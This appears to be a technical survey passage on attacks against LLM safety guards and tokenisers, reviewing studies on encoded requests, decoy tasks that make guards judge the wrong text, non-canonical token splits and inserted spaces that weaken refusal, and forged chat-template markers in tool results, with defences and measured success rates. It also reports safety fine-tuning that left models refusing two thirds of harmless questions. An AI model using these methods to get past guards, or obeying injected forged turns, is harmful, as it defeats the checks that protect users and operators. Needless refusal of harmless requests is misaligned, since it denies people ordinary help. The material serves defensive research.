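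Encoded text is harder to deal with because it can consist entirely of ordinary characters. "Jung vf 2 + 2?" is "What is 2 + 2?" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. Normalisation does not change it, and the guard is usually much less able than the protected model to decode it. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. The gap is smaller when the protected model is also small. Chester notes of his own results that misleading the guard achieves nothing if the protected model cannot understand the request either.

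Developers can train a guard on altered text, but they need to test it on alterations it was not trained on. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard trained on eight kinds of alteration, such as transliteration, swapped keyboard layouts and inserted symbols. Its evaluation also used eight kinds, five of which had appeared in training. The other three were lower case, upper case and informal rewriting, so the results are weak evidence of how the guard would handle an unfamiliar cipher. An exchange classifier can also help, since a decoded answer may be easier to recognise than the encoded question.

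### Guards that grade the wrong text

A guard model can receive every character correctly and still judge the wrong part of the text. Shieldstral, a guard model that Mistral AI released in August 2026, takes a prompt with three fields: an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no safety question, and the document to assess. The field labels are ordinary text, so an untrusted document can imitate them. If a cake recipe also contains an imitation question and a sentence about the weather, the prompt appears to contain two complete tasks, and the guard may assess only the sentence about the weather.

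Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, calls this target rebinding. He took 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral normally flagged and added an imitation task with a harmless decoy. The guard cleared all 75, although each original request was still there in full. When he instead added a sentence telling the guard to disregard the request, it cleared none. In a follow-up with 39 requests, it also cleared none when the decoy was itself harmful. The guard therefore seems to have graded the decoy instead of obeying an instruction to approve the request. With decoys that had intermediate scores, however, the request's own score still partly affected the result.

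Kanwat then tested five guards, including Shieldstral, with 52 families of imitation. Each guard passed at least 93% of the harmful items it normally flagged when attacked with the family that worked best against it. The reason the attacks worked varied by guard. Qwen3Guard was vulnerable mainly to an imitation of its entire task, while Llama Guard 3 passed 41% of the items with only harmless text added at the end. ShieldGemma responded much the same whether the decoy was harmful or harmless, which does not fit target rebinding well. These rates exclude the harmful items that the guards missed without any attack, which were 72% of all harmful items for ShieldGemma and 50% for Shieldstral.

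The obvious fixes did little to stop the attack. Telling Shieldstral to ignore instructions in the document changed nothing, because the attack doesn't rely on instructions. Escaping the labels, stripping them, or surrounding the document with an unpredictable text marker still left the attack with success rates of 88–93%. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that keeps its policy in a separate system message, cleared 72% of the items when the document imitated the guard's format.

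### A document boundary and training on the worst part

Kanwat's defence changes both the guard's input and its training. The software tokenises the document separately, with recognition of reserved tokens turned off, then places one reserved token before the document and another after it. No text in the document can produce either token, so imitation labels stay between the two as ordinary text.

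The training teaches the guard to give the whole document a score at least as high as that of its most harmful part. A frozen copy of the original guard supplies the target:

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over s in S(c) of f₀(s) )

Here c is the content, S(c) is the set of its segments and f₀ is the frozen guard's score. If a request scores 0.97 alone, its decoy scores 0.02 and the two together score 0.03, the target is 0.97. Including f₀(c) preserves the score for harm that appears only when the parts are combined, if the frozen guard could detect it. For content without an attack, the target is f₀(c).

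Kanwat generated the training attacks himself, so he knew where each segment began. The finished guard does not need that information and assesses the document in one pass. The training set had 5,000 texts, nearly all of them attacks, each included once in its original form and twice with changes. It also had 1,250 harmless texts with label-like structure, such as forms and chat logs, to keep the guard from learning to treat labels themselves as suspicious. Training took about 17 minutes on a single graphics card.

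The table compares this defence with simpler ones on Shieldstral. The attacks used families, decoys and questions absent from training. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags when there is no attack.

| Version of the guard | Attack success rate | Recall | False positive rate | Harmless structured text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Boundary alone | 76.8% | 47.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
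| Flagging known label patterns | 23.2% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 58.6% |
| Splitting at known labels, taking the highest score | 23.4% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Training alone, two runs | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 5.0% |
| Boundary and training | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% |

The boundary alone had no effect because the model had never learned what the two tokens meant. The pattern-based methods failed mainly when the labels were in other languages. Nearly all of the improvement came from training, but training did not make the guard better at recognising harm, and the trained versions still missed more than half of the harmful items in the clean sample. The small changes in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and the sample was too small to rule out a loss larger than Kanwat's limit.

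He also tried a simpler training target, the score of the original text without the attack. This reduced attack success almost as much, to 2.1%, but it trained the guard to ignore text after an imitation label. When harmless text preceded an imitation task with a harmful document, this version flagged only 0.8% of cases. The guard trained on the worst part flagged all such cases when the harmful text had appeared in training, and at least 95.5% when it had not.

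### Attacks that adapt to the defence

All the attacks in the table placed the imitation task after the request. Kanwat also ran an automated search that tried many variations and used the trained guard's score to choose the next ones. The search got 47 of 50 harmful items past the guard when the defence used training alone, and 34 when it used both parts. This was the only test in which the boundary clearly helped, and the result comes from one training run of each version.

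Most of the successful attempts placed the imitation before the request, an arrangement found in only 162 of the 10,000 altered training examples. More examples of that kind might help, but they would not solve the whole problem, because on 26 of the 47 items the same search also succeeded with ordinary harmless text and no imitation labels. This suggests a broader weakness in how the guard scores mixed content.

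The training also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. Attack success fell from 82.0% to 2.5%, while the share of harmless texts flagged when they contained a harmless imitation task rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. Such text could appear in a legitimate discussion of guard prompts. Kanwat measured only the guards' verdicts, so the attack rates are upper limits on the harm that a complete system would produce.

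Operators can make a score-guided search harder by returning only a verdict, but this offers limited protection when the guard's weights are public, as Shieldstral's are. Attackers can also use scores from an open guard to attack a closed one. Hackett and colleagues used scores from Protect AI's open guard to choose which words to change in attacks on Azure Prompt Shield, which returns no scores. For prompt injections, this improved seven of the eight word-level techniques, by up to ten percentage points.

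## One text, many token sequences

The canonical tokenisation is usually one of many token sequences that spell a text. Each is a different input to the model, and safety training that works on one may work less well on another.

### Counting the segmentations

A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters. Each gap either contains a token boundary or does not, so the text has at most 2^(n−1) segmentations. The actual number is lower if the vocabulary lacks some of the pieces.

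The toy vocabulary from the first section contains single letters plus "ug", "un" and "hug". The word "hugs" has three gaps between letters, so it can be split in 2³ = 8 ways, but only three of these use only tokens in the vocabulary.

| Segmentation | Status |
|---|---|
| hug, s | Canonical |
| h, ug, s | Non-canonical |
| h, u, g, s | Non-canonical |

The other five would need "hu", "gs", "ugs" or "hugs" as a token. Software can count the segmentations of a longer text without listing them. If N(i) is the number of ways to split the first i characters, then

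N(0) = 1

N(i) = sum of N(j) over every j for which characters j + 1 to i form a token

For "hugs", the number of token sequences that spell the first k characters, N(k), is 1, 1, 3 and 3 for k = 1 to 4. The maximum number of sequences is 2^13, or 8,192, for the 14-character text "What is 2 + 2?" and about 6 × 10^29 for a text of 100 characters.

The canonical sequence sometimes seems unnatural to a person. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin".

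### Who can choose the sequence

A caller who submits token IDs can choose any of these sequences. With the toy tokeniser, this caller could send "h, ug, s", and a filter that decodes the IDs would still receive "hugs". A caller who can only submit text cannot choose, because the tokeniser always turns "hugs" into "hug, s". This caller has to change the characters to get different tokens, for example to "hu gs", and the filter also receives that change. The same limit applies to anyone who plants instructions in a web page or an e-mail, since the application retrieves them as characters.

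*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes software for testing models, reports that most hosted services accept only text and that some token sequences cannot come from any text. Suppose a tester tokenises "h" and "ugs" separately and gets "h" and "ug, s". Each result is canonical, but the tokeniser splits the joined text, "hugs", as "hug, s", so nobody can produce "h, ug, s" by typing. When the developers checked whole conversations instead of separate parts, they caught 2% more unreachable sequences, and the correction affected 94% of the test runs. A test that counts such sequences as successful attacks overstates what a text-only caller can do.

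### Meaning survives better than refusal

Models can often correctly process segmentations that their tokenisers never produce. In *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck gave three small open models 15 multiple-choice questions in many different segmentations. Accuracy fell gradually as the sequences moved further from the canonical one. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports large differences between models on standard tests. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

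| Model | Canonical | Random segmentation | One character per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.3% | 78.7% | 69.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85.4% | 48.4% | 36.4% |

Refusal was less robust to changes in segmentation. Geh and colleagues changed only the segmentation of harmful requests and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered the request. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.02 for all three models to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Gemma 2 and 0.21 for OLMo 2. In a test with one request, Llama 3's score fell again for the token sequences furthest from the canonical one, probably because the model could no longer interpret the request well.

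Guard models also missed more requests when the token sequences were altered. Llama Guard, which shares Llama 3's tokeniser, missed 3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16% in altered form. The increase occurs only if the guard receives the caller's token IDs. A guard that tokenises the decoded text itself would still miss only 3%.

Geh and colleagues use training to explain why a model may understand a harmful request split into unusual tokens but fail to refuse it. During pre-training, the model sees so much text that it learns to recognize a word split in many different ways. Safety training comes later, uses far less data and presents only canonical sequences, so what the model learns about refusing may not extend to as many splits.

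### Re-tokenising every input

A provider can decode each submitted sequence and tokenise the text again, so that the model receives the canonical sequence whatever the caller sent. Geh and colleagues write that this would solve the problem completely if every token had its own string. But several IDs can decode to the same string, and re-tokenising then discards the record of which one the caller chose. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". The researchers counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

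These counts probably overstate the loss. Byte-level vocabularies contain many tokens that hold only part of a character, and decoding software usually shows each one, when decoded by itself, as the same replacement symbol. In a complete text, they combine into ordinary characters. About 790 tokens that all decode to that symbol would be enough to exceed the Llama 3 figure.

A provider can also reject non-canonical input instead of rewriting it. The rule is to accept a sequence v only if

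encode(decode(v)) = v

A caller who obtained the IDs from a lossless tokeniser will always pass, because decoding them returns the original text and encoding that text returns the same IDs. Duplicate tokens do not affect this. The rule needs an exception for the model's earlier replies, because the model sometimes generates non-canonical sequences. Reserved tokens also need separate treatment, since they do not stand for text.

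Geh and colleagues raise two further objections. Some customers need token-level access for fine-tuning or computing embeddings, and a restriction at the interface doesn't protect open models, whose users run the tokeniser themselves. They conclude that developers may have to build safety into pre-training. This is a good argument about open models, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking input to a hosted model, because the provider controls the only route by which token IDs reach the model and the check adds little overhead.

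### Breaking up words by changing the characters

Re-tokenising does not undo a change to the characters themselves, because the token sequence is already canonical for the changed text. If someone types "hu gs", the tokeniser splits at the space before it applies any merges, so the result contains "h, u" and "g, s" instead of "hug". *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested how such fragments affect refusal in five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

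They measured what they call the logit gap, at the position where the model is about to write the first token of its reply:

gap = highest logit among refusal openings − highest logit among compliant openings

Refusal openings include "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and compliant openings include "Sure" and "Here". If the best refusal opening has a logit of 12 and the best compliant one has 9, the gap is 3, and the model is about 20 (e³) times as likely to choose the refusal opening as the compliant one. If the gap is negative, the compliant opening is more likely. The measure is imperfect because "I" can also begin a helpful answer, and a model can start to comply and then stop.

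The researchers took 50 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, and used software to insert spaces that reduced the gap. The table shows how often this turned a positive gap negative. A judge model then assessed replies from four of the five models.

| Model | Positive gap at first | Gap turned negative | Replies judged | Fully harmful | Partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
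| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3 4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 41 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 46 | 12 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 39 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 | 5 | 11 |

Spaces flipped the refusal trigger for 80–100% of the prompts that a model initially leaned towards refusing. Of the 167 replies judged, 80 (48%) were at least partly harmful, including 30 (18%) that were fully harmful. The judge received only the first 300 characters of each reply, so it could have missed later harm. The high flip rates are unsurprising, because the software chose where to put the spaces to lower the gap.

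The gap predicts refusals better in some models than in others. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability was 0.98 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen 3, 0.80 for Mistral and 0.66 for Qwen 2.5.

### Cause and correlation

Li and colleagues explain their results by arguing that changed characters break important words into fragments, which weaken the refusal signal, and that safety training never taught the model to refuse fragmented requests. Some of their experiments changed one factor and measured the effect, but others only found correlations.

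| Experiment | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altering one safety-related word or one neutral word | Causal | Altering the safety-related word got past refusal more often on all six models tested, but produced more harmful replies on only four |
| Unicode changes that leave the important words whole | Causal | Less than half the effect of inserted spaces, on one model |
| Replacing activations from a fragmented prompt with those from the clean prompt | Causal | Partly or fully restores the gap |
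| Dividing the gap into contributions from each layer | Descriptive | Refusal comes mainly from about the last 30% of layers |
| Models before and after the training that turns them into assistants | Comparison | Average gap of 1.6–2.6 before, 9.0–15.7 after |
| Search for fragmented prompts in public safety data | Correlational | None in 30,000 examples |

The researchers also made about 520,000 single-character changes. Every one altered the token sequence, but only 13–25% changed the gap by more than one point, and the sensitive positions were mostly in safety-related words. The effect therefore depends on which word the change breaks up, not just on whether the token sequence is unusual.

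A space or a misspelling changes a word's appearance as well as its tokens, so these experiments cannot fully separate the two effects. Geh and colleagues had earlier changed only the segmentation, keeping every character the same, and found that this alone can weaken refusal. Their results do not show how much of the effect of inserted spaces comes from segmentation.

The evidence about layers is more mixed than the summary "late layers" suggests. When Li and colleagues divided the gap among the layers, they found that most layers pushed towards compliance and a few late ones outweighed them. This calculation accounts for 65–87% of the gap. In the activation experiment, the researchers measured

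restoration = (patched gap − fragmented gap) / (clean gap − fragmented gap)

A value of 1 means the clean activations fully undid the damage. In four of the five models, the layer with the largest effect came before the late group: layer 19 in both Qwen models, 14 in Llama and 9 in Mistral. Middle layers may carry information about what the request means, and late layers may turn that information into a refusal, which would explain both results. The exact layers are uncertain because there were 20 prompts per model and the margins of error were about 16 to 21 percentage points.

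The search of training data covered three public datasets. In tests on artificial examples, the detector found all or nearly all of those with digits in place of letters or irregular capitals, and all of the heavily spaced ones, but only 30% of the lightly spaced ones. The datasets are also a proxy for the private data that the models' makers used. Even if that data contained no fragmented prompts either, this would not prove that their absence explains the models' failures to refuse. Adding such prompts to the training data and checking whether refusal improves would test this directly.

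### Filtering by characters per token

An operator can try to repair or detect the altered text before turning to training. Li and colleagues tested normalisation that reverses common substitutions. It restored refusal for 60–100% of the prompts with digits in place of letters and 75–100% of those with changed capitals. On four of the five models, it did not restore refusal for any of the prompts with inserted spaces. Some of these figures are based on three prompts or fewer.

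Detection can make use of the tokeniser itself. Because byte-pair encoding merges only common strings, unusual text breaks into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* turns this into a filter with one number:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple letter-shifting cipher, so the average number of characters per token falls from 4.8 to 2.1. The researchers set a threshold for each of four tokenisers, between 2.69 and 2.92, and flagged any text that scored below it. They tested nearly 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.9%.

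Accuracy on this collection does not show how many false alarms an operator would get, because five sixths of the texts were encoded and real traffic is mostly ordinary. For each tokeniser, however, accuracy was identical on four of the encodings, which suggests that nearly all the errors were the same ordinary prompts. If so, the false positive rate would be about 0.4–1.2%, or 4,000 to 12,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

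Some ordinary text also has a low score. "What is 2 + 2?" has 14 characters in eight tokens, or 1.75 characters per token, so all four thresholds would flag it. Chinese and Arabic text scores low too. The researchers suggest using the older GPT-2 tokeniser to recognise these scripts, since it usually splits their characters into fragments of bytes. Counting the characters in each decoded fragment then gives a higher total than the original text has. This keeps ordinary Chinese from looking like a cipher, but the researchers did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

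The filter is least suited to messages in which only a few words have changed. A message of 400 characters and 100 tokens scores 4.0. If one added space breaks a word into four extra tokens, the score is still about 3.9. *Broken-Token* proposes checking short windows of tokens for this reason, but gives only an example, with no error rates. It also does not test inserted spaces or an attacker who knows the threshold. The filter can find wholly encoded messages with little compute, and an operator could send those to a stronger guard instead of blocking them.

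### Varied segmentation in training

If models are sensitive to segmentations absent from their training data, developers can train them on more segmentations. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. They trained one version only on canonical token sequences and others on randomly chosen segmentations of the same text.

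The canonically trained version answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with normal segmentation and 64.2% with random segmentation. When the researchers chose the segmentation to cause mistakes, its accuracy fell to 6.1%. The best version trained on varied segmentations answered 69.6% correctly under this kind of attack. Training on varied segmentations did not noticeably reduce accuracy on normal input, and it adds no overhead when the model is in use.

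The method of choosing random segmentations affects robustness. An earlier method repeatedly splits a token into two smaller tokens. It can never turn "revolution" into "re, vol, ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because the first split has to produce one of them. Steger and colleagues instead sampled evenly from all segmentations with a given number of splits, and models trained this way withstood deliberate attacks better. They also tried putting ten solved examples with varied segmentation before the question instead of training the model, but this brought only mild improvements.

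All these tests measure question answering, not refusal. A model that reads fragments better might recognise harmful requests more often, but it might also answer them more competently. The method therefore needs a separate test with safety training.

### Fine-tuning on fragmented prompts

Li and colleagues came closer to such a test by including the fragmented prompts in safety training. They trained 55 versions of the five models and evaluated 68 combinations of model and settings. Some versions learned to reproduce written refusals (supervised fine-tuning), and others learned from pairs of replies to prefer the refusal over a harmful answer (direct preference optimisation). For the versions trained on fragmented prompts, half of the harmful training prompts contained the same kinds of change as the attack.

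The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning with fragmented prompts, at the largest training size the researchers used for all five models. The attack tries many random character changes on each harmful request. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
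|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.5% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 13.6% |

The researchers report that the training closed the gap on three of the five families (Llama, Gemma and Mistral), but only by making the models refuse harmless prompts as well. For Llama and Gemma, attack success fell sharply, but the models also refused two thirds of the safe questions. The claim is weaker for Mistral, whose attack success fell by only 4.5 percentage points, even though inserted spaces flipped its refusal trigger in 22% of cases after training, down from more than 90%. Different judge models disagreed by up to 18 points about the attack success rate of a single version, so a 4.5-point drop is weak evidence of improvement.

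Training on clean prompts had nearly the same effect on Llama, which then refused 67.6% of the harmless questions. The fragmented examples were not needed to make the model refuse more in general. This weakens the idea that missing examples are the main cause of the problem. However, the researchers trained only small sets of added weights, and more extensive training might use the examples better.

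Preference training left refusals of harmless prompts almost unchanged but did not reliably stop the attack. The best result on Mistral was a drop in attack success from 35% to 28%. When the researchers repeated the training with less data and four random starting points, attack success ranged from 20% to 37%.

A separate guard model did better than either kind of training. With Llama Guard 3 as an input filter, attack success fell to 10% on Llama and 7% on Mistral, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The attack used random changes, but an attacker could design changes to mislead the guard. A guard of that size also roughly doubles the parameters the operator has to serve.

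Reasoning before the reply helped in some cases. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen 3 complied with 1.5% of 200 altered requests, compared with 5.5% with it off, and it usually wrote out the broken words correctly before refusing. Telling the models to analyse the request before answering raised Mistral's refusal rate from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%.

### The tokeniser file

All of these checks assume that the tokeniser is the one the model was trained with. Its vocabulary, merges, reserved tokens and normalisation settings usually sit in one or more small files beside the weights. If someone removes the merge of "h" and "ug" from the toy tokeniser, it will encode "hugs" as "h, ug, s" for every user. The rule encode(decode(v)) = v would accept this previously non-canonical sequence, because it relies on the altered file.

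A changed file can also alter what the model receives. Suppose someone swaps the IDs of "2" and "3". A user asks "What is 2 + 2?", and the model receives the tokens for "What is 3 + 3?". The model answers "3 + 3 = 6", which the decoder displays as "2 + 2 = 6". The weights are intact, and the input and output text filters receive exactly what the user typed and saw.

The provider should therefore fix the versions of the tokeniser and the weights together. Before loading the files, the serving software can compute a cryptographic hash (a short value that changes if any byte changes) and compare it with one that the model's maker has published or signed. A matching hash does not show that the original was sound, and it does not detect a new version of the tokeniser library that interprets the same file differently. To detect such a library change, the provider can keep a list of texts with their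 correct token IDs and test the tokeniser against it at every update. The list should include unusual spaces, several scripts and the reserved tokens. It also helps to log the token IDs that the model received, as *AdversariaLLM* does in its tests, because a log of the text would look the same before and after a change in tokenisation.

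## Reserved tokens and who is speaking

Re-tokenising a caller's input makes the token sequence canonical, but the sequence can still contain a forged role marker. In most tokenisers, the canonical encoding of a marker's text is the marker token. Someone can therefore open a message by typing the characters that the chat template uses to open one, and the resulting tokens satisfy the rule encode(decode(v)) = v.

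### How text becomes a reserved token

A chat template usually produces text rather than token IDs, with each reserved token written as a short string of characters. Before applying any merges, the tokeniser searches the text for the strings listed in its table of added tokens and replaces each one with its ID. The text contains no record of whether the template or a message supplied a given string.

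Suppose a template opens each user message with the string START-USER, which the tokeniser maps to ID 9001. A customer pastes a log line containing START-USER into a support chat and asks what the string means. The tokeniser converts the string to 9001, so the model receives the start of a second user message in the middle of the first. An attacker could deliberately do the same by putting the string in a web page, followed by an instruction that seems to come from the user.

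Developers of open models can't keep the strings secret, because anyone who runs the model needs the template. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that if a marker appears inside a tool result, a version of vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes it to the model as the reserved ID. Some hosted services instead reject messages that contain reserved strings.

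### An audit of 256 tokenisers

*Nameless Tokenization* reports how common the problem is. The researchers took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokeniser would not load safely. For each remaining model, they identified the reserved tokens that the chat template writes and put the matching strings into a user message. All 256 tokenisers turned at least one of these strings into a reserved token.

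The usual advice is to turn on an option in Hugging Face's library that splits special tokens into ordinary pieces. With it on, 56.6% of the tokenisers were still forgeable. The table shows some of the larger families.

| Family | Tokenisers | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| NVIDIA | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
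| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 100% | 0% |
| All 256 | 256 | 100% | 56.6% |

The option misses some tokens because it splits only the added tokens that a configuration file labels as special. In 56.2% of the models, at least one token that the template writes lacks this label. The unlabeled tokens are most often those that mark the start and end of tool calls, tool results and passages of reasoning. Model makers probably leave the label off because the library can drop special tokens when it decodes a reply, and the application needs the tool markers to find the call. The option therefore often protects the boundary between user and assistant but not the channel through which an agent (a model that acts through tools) receives text from strangers.

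Zhan and colleagues found the same gap with a different count. The 400 most downloaded chat models share only 67 distinct tokeniser configurations, and in 33 of these the option does not affect tool markers. Of the 400 models, 255 use one of those 33 configurations.

### Nameless tokenisation

Let C be the set of reserved tokens that the template writes, and E(t) the tokens that the software produces from a message text t. Nobody can forge a marker from text if

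E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

Standard software breaks this condition because one function tokenises both the template and the messages. The template has to be able to produce reserved tokens, and the messages must not. Nameless tokenisation separates the two jobs:

1. Copy the tokeniser, empty the copy's table of added tokens, and remove the component that inserts a start-of-text marker. This copy, the content encoder, keeps the same vocabulary and merges.
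2. Fill in the template with placeholders instead of messages, so that every reserved spelling in the result comes from the template.
3. Replace those spellings with their IDs.
4. Put the messages back and pass everything between the IDs to the content encoder, in stretches as long as possible.

The long stretches matter because tokenising two pieces of text separately can give different tokens from tokenising them together, as with "h" and "ugs" in the previous section. In the support chat, the template's own marker still becomes 9001, while the customer's START-USER becomes a few ordinary tokens, so the model receives every character of the question. On attack-free prompts for five models, the procedure always produced the same tokens as standard tokenisation.

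This guarantee covers every possible text, so the provider needs no list of forbidden strings. But it holds only if nothing except the table can produce the reserved IDs. Zhan and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, another open model, has five tool markers in its ordinary vocabulary, so emptying the table does not remove them. They wrote an encoder that picks the shortest split of the text that avoids those IDs. Such a split always exists because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

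They also describe a shortcut that fails without an error message. A programmer can bypass the table by calling the merge step directly, but this also skips the step that prepares text for merging, so emoji disappear, along with some accents and leading spaces. The marker strings a programmer would naturally test still come out correctly.

Nameless tokenisation does not protect against instructions in plain language or callers who submit token IDs directly. It also leaves the marker's characters in the text, where the model can still respond to them.

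### What removing the ID achieved

*Nameless Tokenization* tested five open models on 296 items that involved classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, or answering questions about a passage. The system message stated only the task. The researchers added to each text an instruction to print a fixed code, and varied only what came before that instruction. The table gives average attack success rates. Stripping deletes marker strings from the message, and masking replaces them with a placeholder.

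| Before the instruction | Standard | Stripping | Masking | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Misspelt markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

For forged user turns, most of the attack's effect came from how the marker looked as text. Markers written in ordinary tokens raised the success rate by 30.4 points over the bare instruction, and using the reserved token IDs added only 7.1 more. With a second, differently worded instruction, the reserved IDs added nothing on average.

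The success rate of forged tool results fell sharply, from 33.1% to 7.4%, but this result covers only two models because only two of the templates have a tool role. Almost all of the drop comes from Qwen 3.8 27B, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. On Ministral 3 8B, the attack hardly ever worked with either kind of tokenisation.

With the defence, forged system turns succeeded more often on Gemma, Llama and Ministral, less often on Qwen, and about as often on gpt-oss-20b. The increase probably occurs because ordinary tokens leave the injected instruction inside the user message that the model is about to answer, whereas real markers put it in a separate system message followed by an empty user turn. An operator who measured only this attack would conclude that the defence does harm.

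Stripping did better than nameless tokenisation against forged user turns, but it also removes markers from legitimate text, such as a log that a programmer wants to debug. The researchers wrote 200 questions that required the models to copy, count, identify or redact markers in a block of text. Accuracy was 8.5% with standard tokenisation, 2.2% with stripping, 23.0% with masking and 59.9% with nameless tokenisation. Masking can also help an attacker. On Ministral, it raised the success rate of forged tool results from 0% to 76.7%.

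### The same characters, with and without reserved IDs

Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect from the IDs. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent calls a tool for the user and the tool's result contains an instruction to call a different, harmful tool. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool. They wrapped the instruction in forged markers and compared encoding the markers as reserved IDs with encoding them as ordinary tokens. The characters were the same in both cases.

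Splitting a marker also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which could affect the model by itself. As a control, the researchers kept the reserved IDs and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the token counts matched. They then measured

gap = attack success (reserved IDs, matched length) − attack success (ordinary tokens)

The last column of the table is for a version of the attack with role labels in plain words and no markers.

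| Model | Attack | Reserved IDs, matched length | Ordinary tokens | Gap in points | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
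| Seed-OSS 36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 | 41.6% |

Removing the reserved IDs cut attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four families, and the added length made almost no difference. Qwen3 8B is the exception because it can detect the imitated message boundary from the characters, and it does so partly in its written reasoning. Suppressing that reasoning lowered direct-harm success with ordinary tokens from 75.3% to 35.8% and widened the gap between reserved IDs and ordinary tokens to 49.8 points.

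In an earlier experiment, Deng and colleagues split markers into single characters and found no effect on Qwen3 8B. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's tool, and it was almost 100% both before and after the split. Zhan and colleagues repeated that measurement and also found almost no change, yet the same split reduced the rate of successful attacks by 54 points. The probability had been too close to its maximum to show the difference.

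To find out where the effect arises, the researchers kept every token in place and changed only the embedding vector at each marker. On Llama, the success rate was 98.2% with the original vector, 96.1% with the vector of an unrelated reserved token, and 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker. One ordinary token's vector worked as well as the original, so the effect is not exclusive to reserved IDs.

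Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to create this effect. The researchers compared three models before and after tuning. Before tuning, none of them clearly favoured the attacker's tool when the markers had reserved IDs. Tuning shifted all three towards it, probably because reserved markers appear in the tuning data only at real message boundaries.

### Why the two results differ

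Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the settings can be compared. The table gives attack success with reserved IDs and with ordinary tokens, without the adjustment for length.

| Setting | Where the attack text arrives | Reserved IDs | Ordinary tokens | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and questions, task stated only | User message | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 |
| The same, with a sentence telling the model to treat the user message as data | User message | 98.3% | 50.0% | 48.3 |
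| Agent with tools, direct harm | Tool result | 98.2% | 39.7% | 58.5 |
| Agent with tools, data theft | Tool result | 99.5% | 49.1% | 50.4 |

In the first setting, the attack text is in the user's message, where instructions normally appear, and the model has not been told to ignore them. Text that only looks like a new message is enough for the attack to succeed, so using reserved IDs adds almost nothing. The IDs matter more when a defensive sentence is added. On Llama, that sentence cut the success rate of a bare instruction from 63.5% to 4.1%, but a forged turn with reserved IDs still succeeded 98.3% of the time because it closes the message that the sentence covers and opens another.

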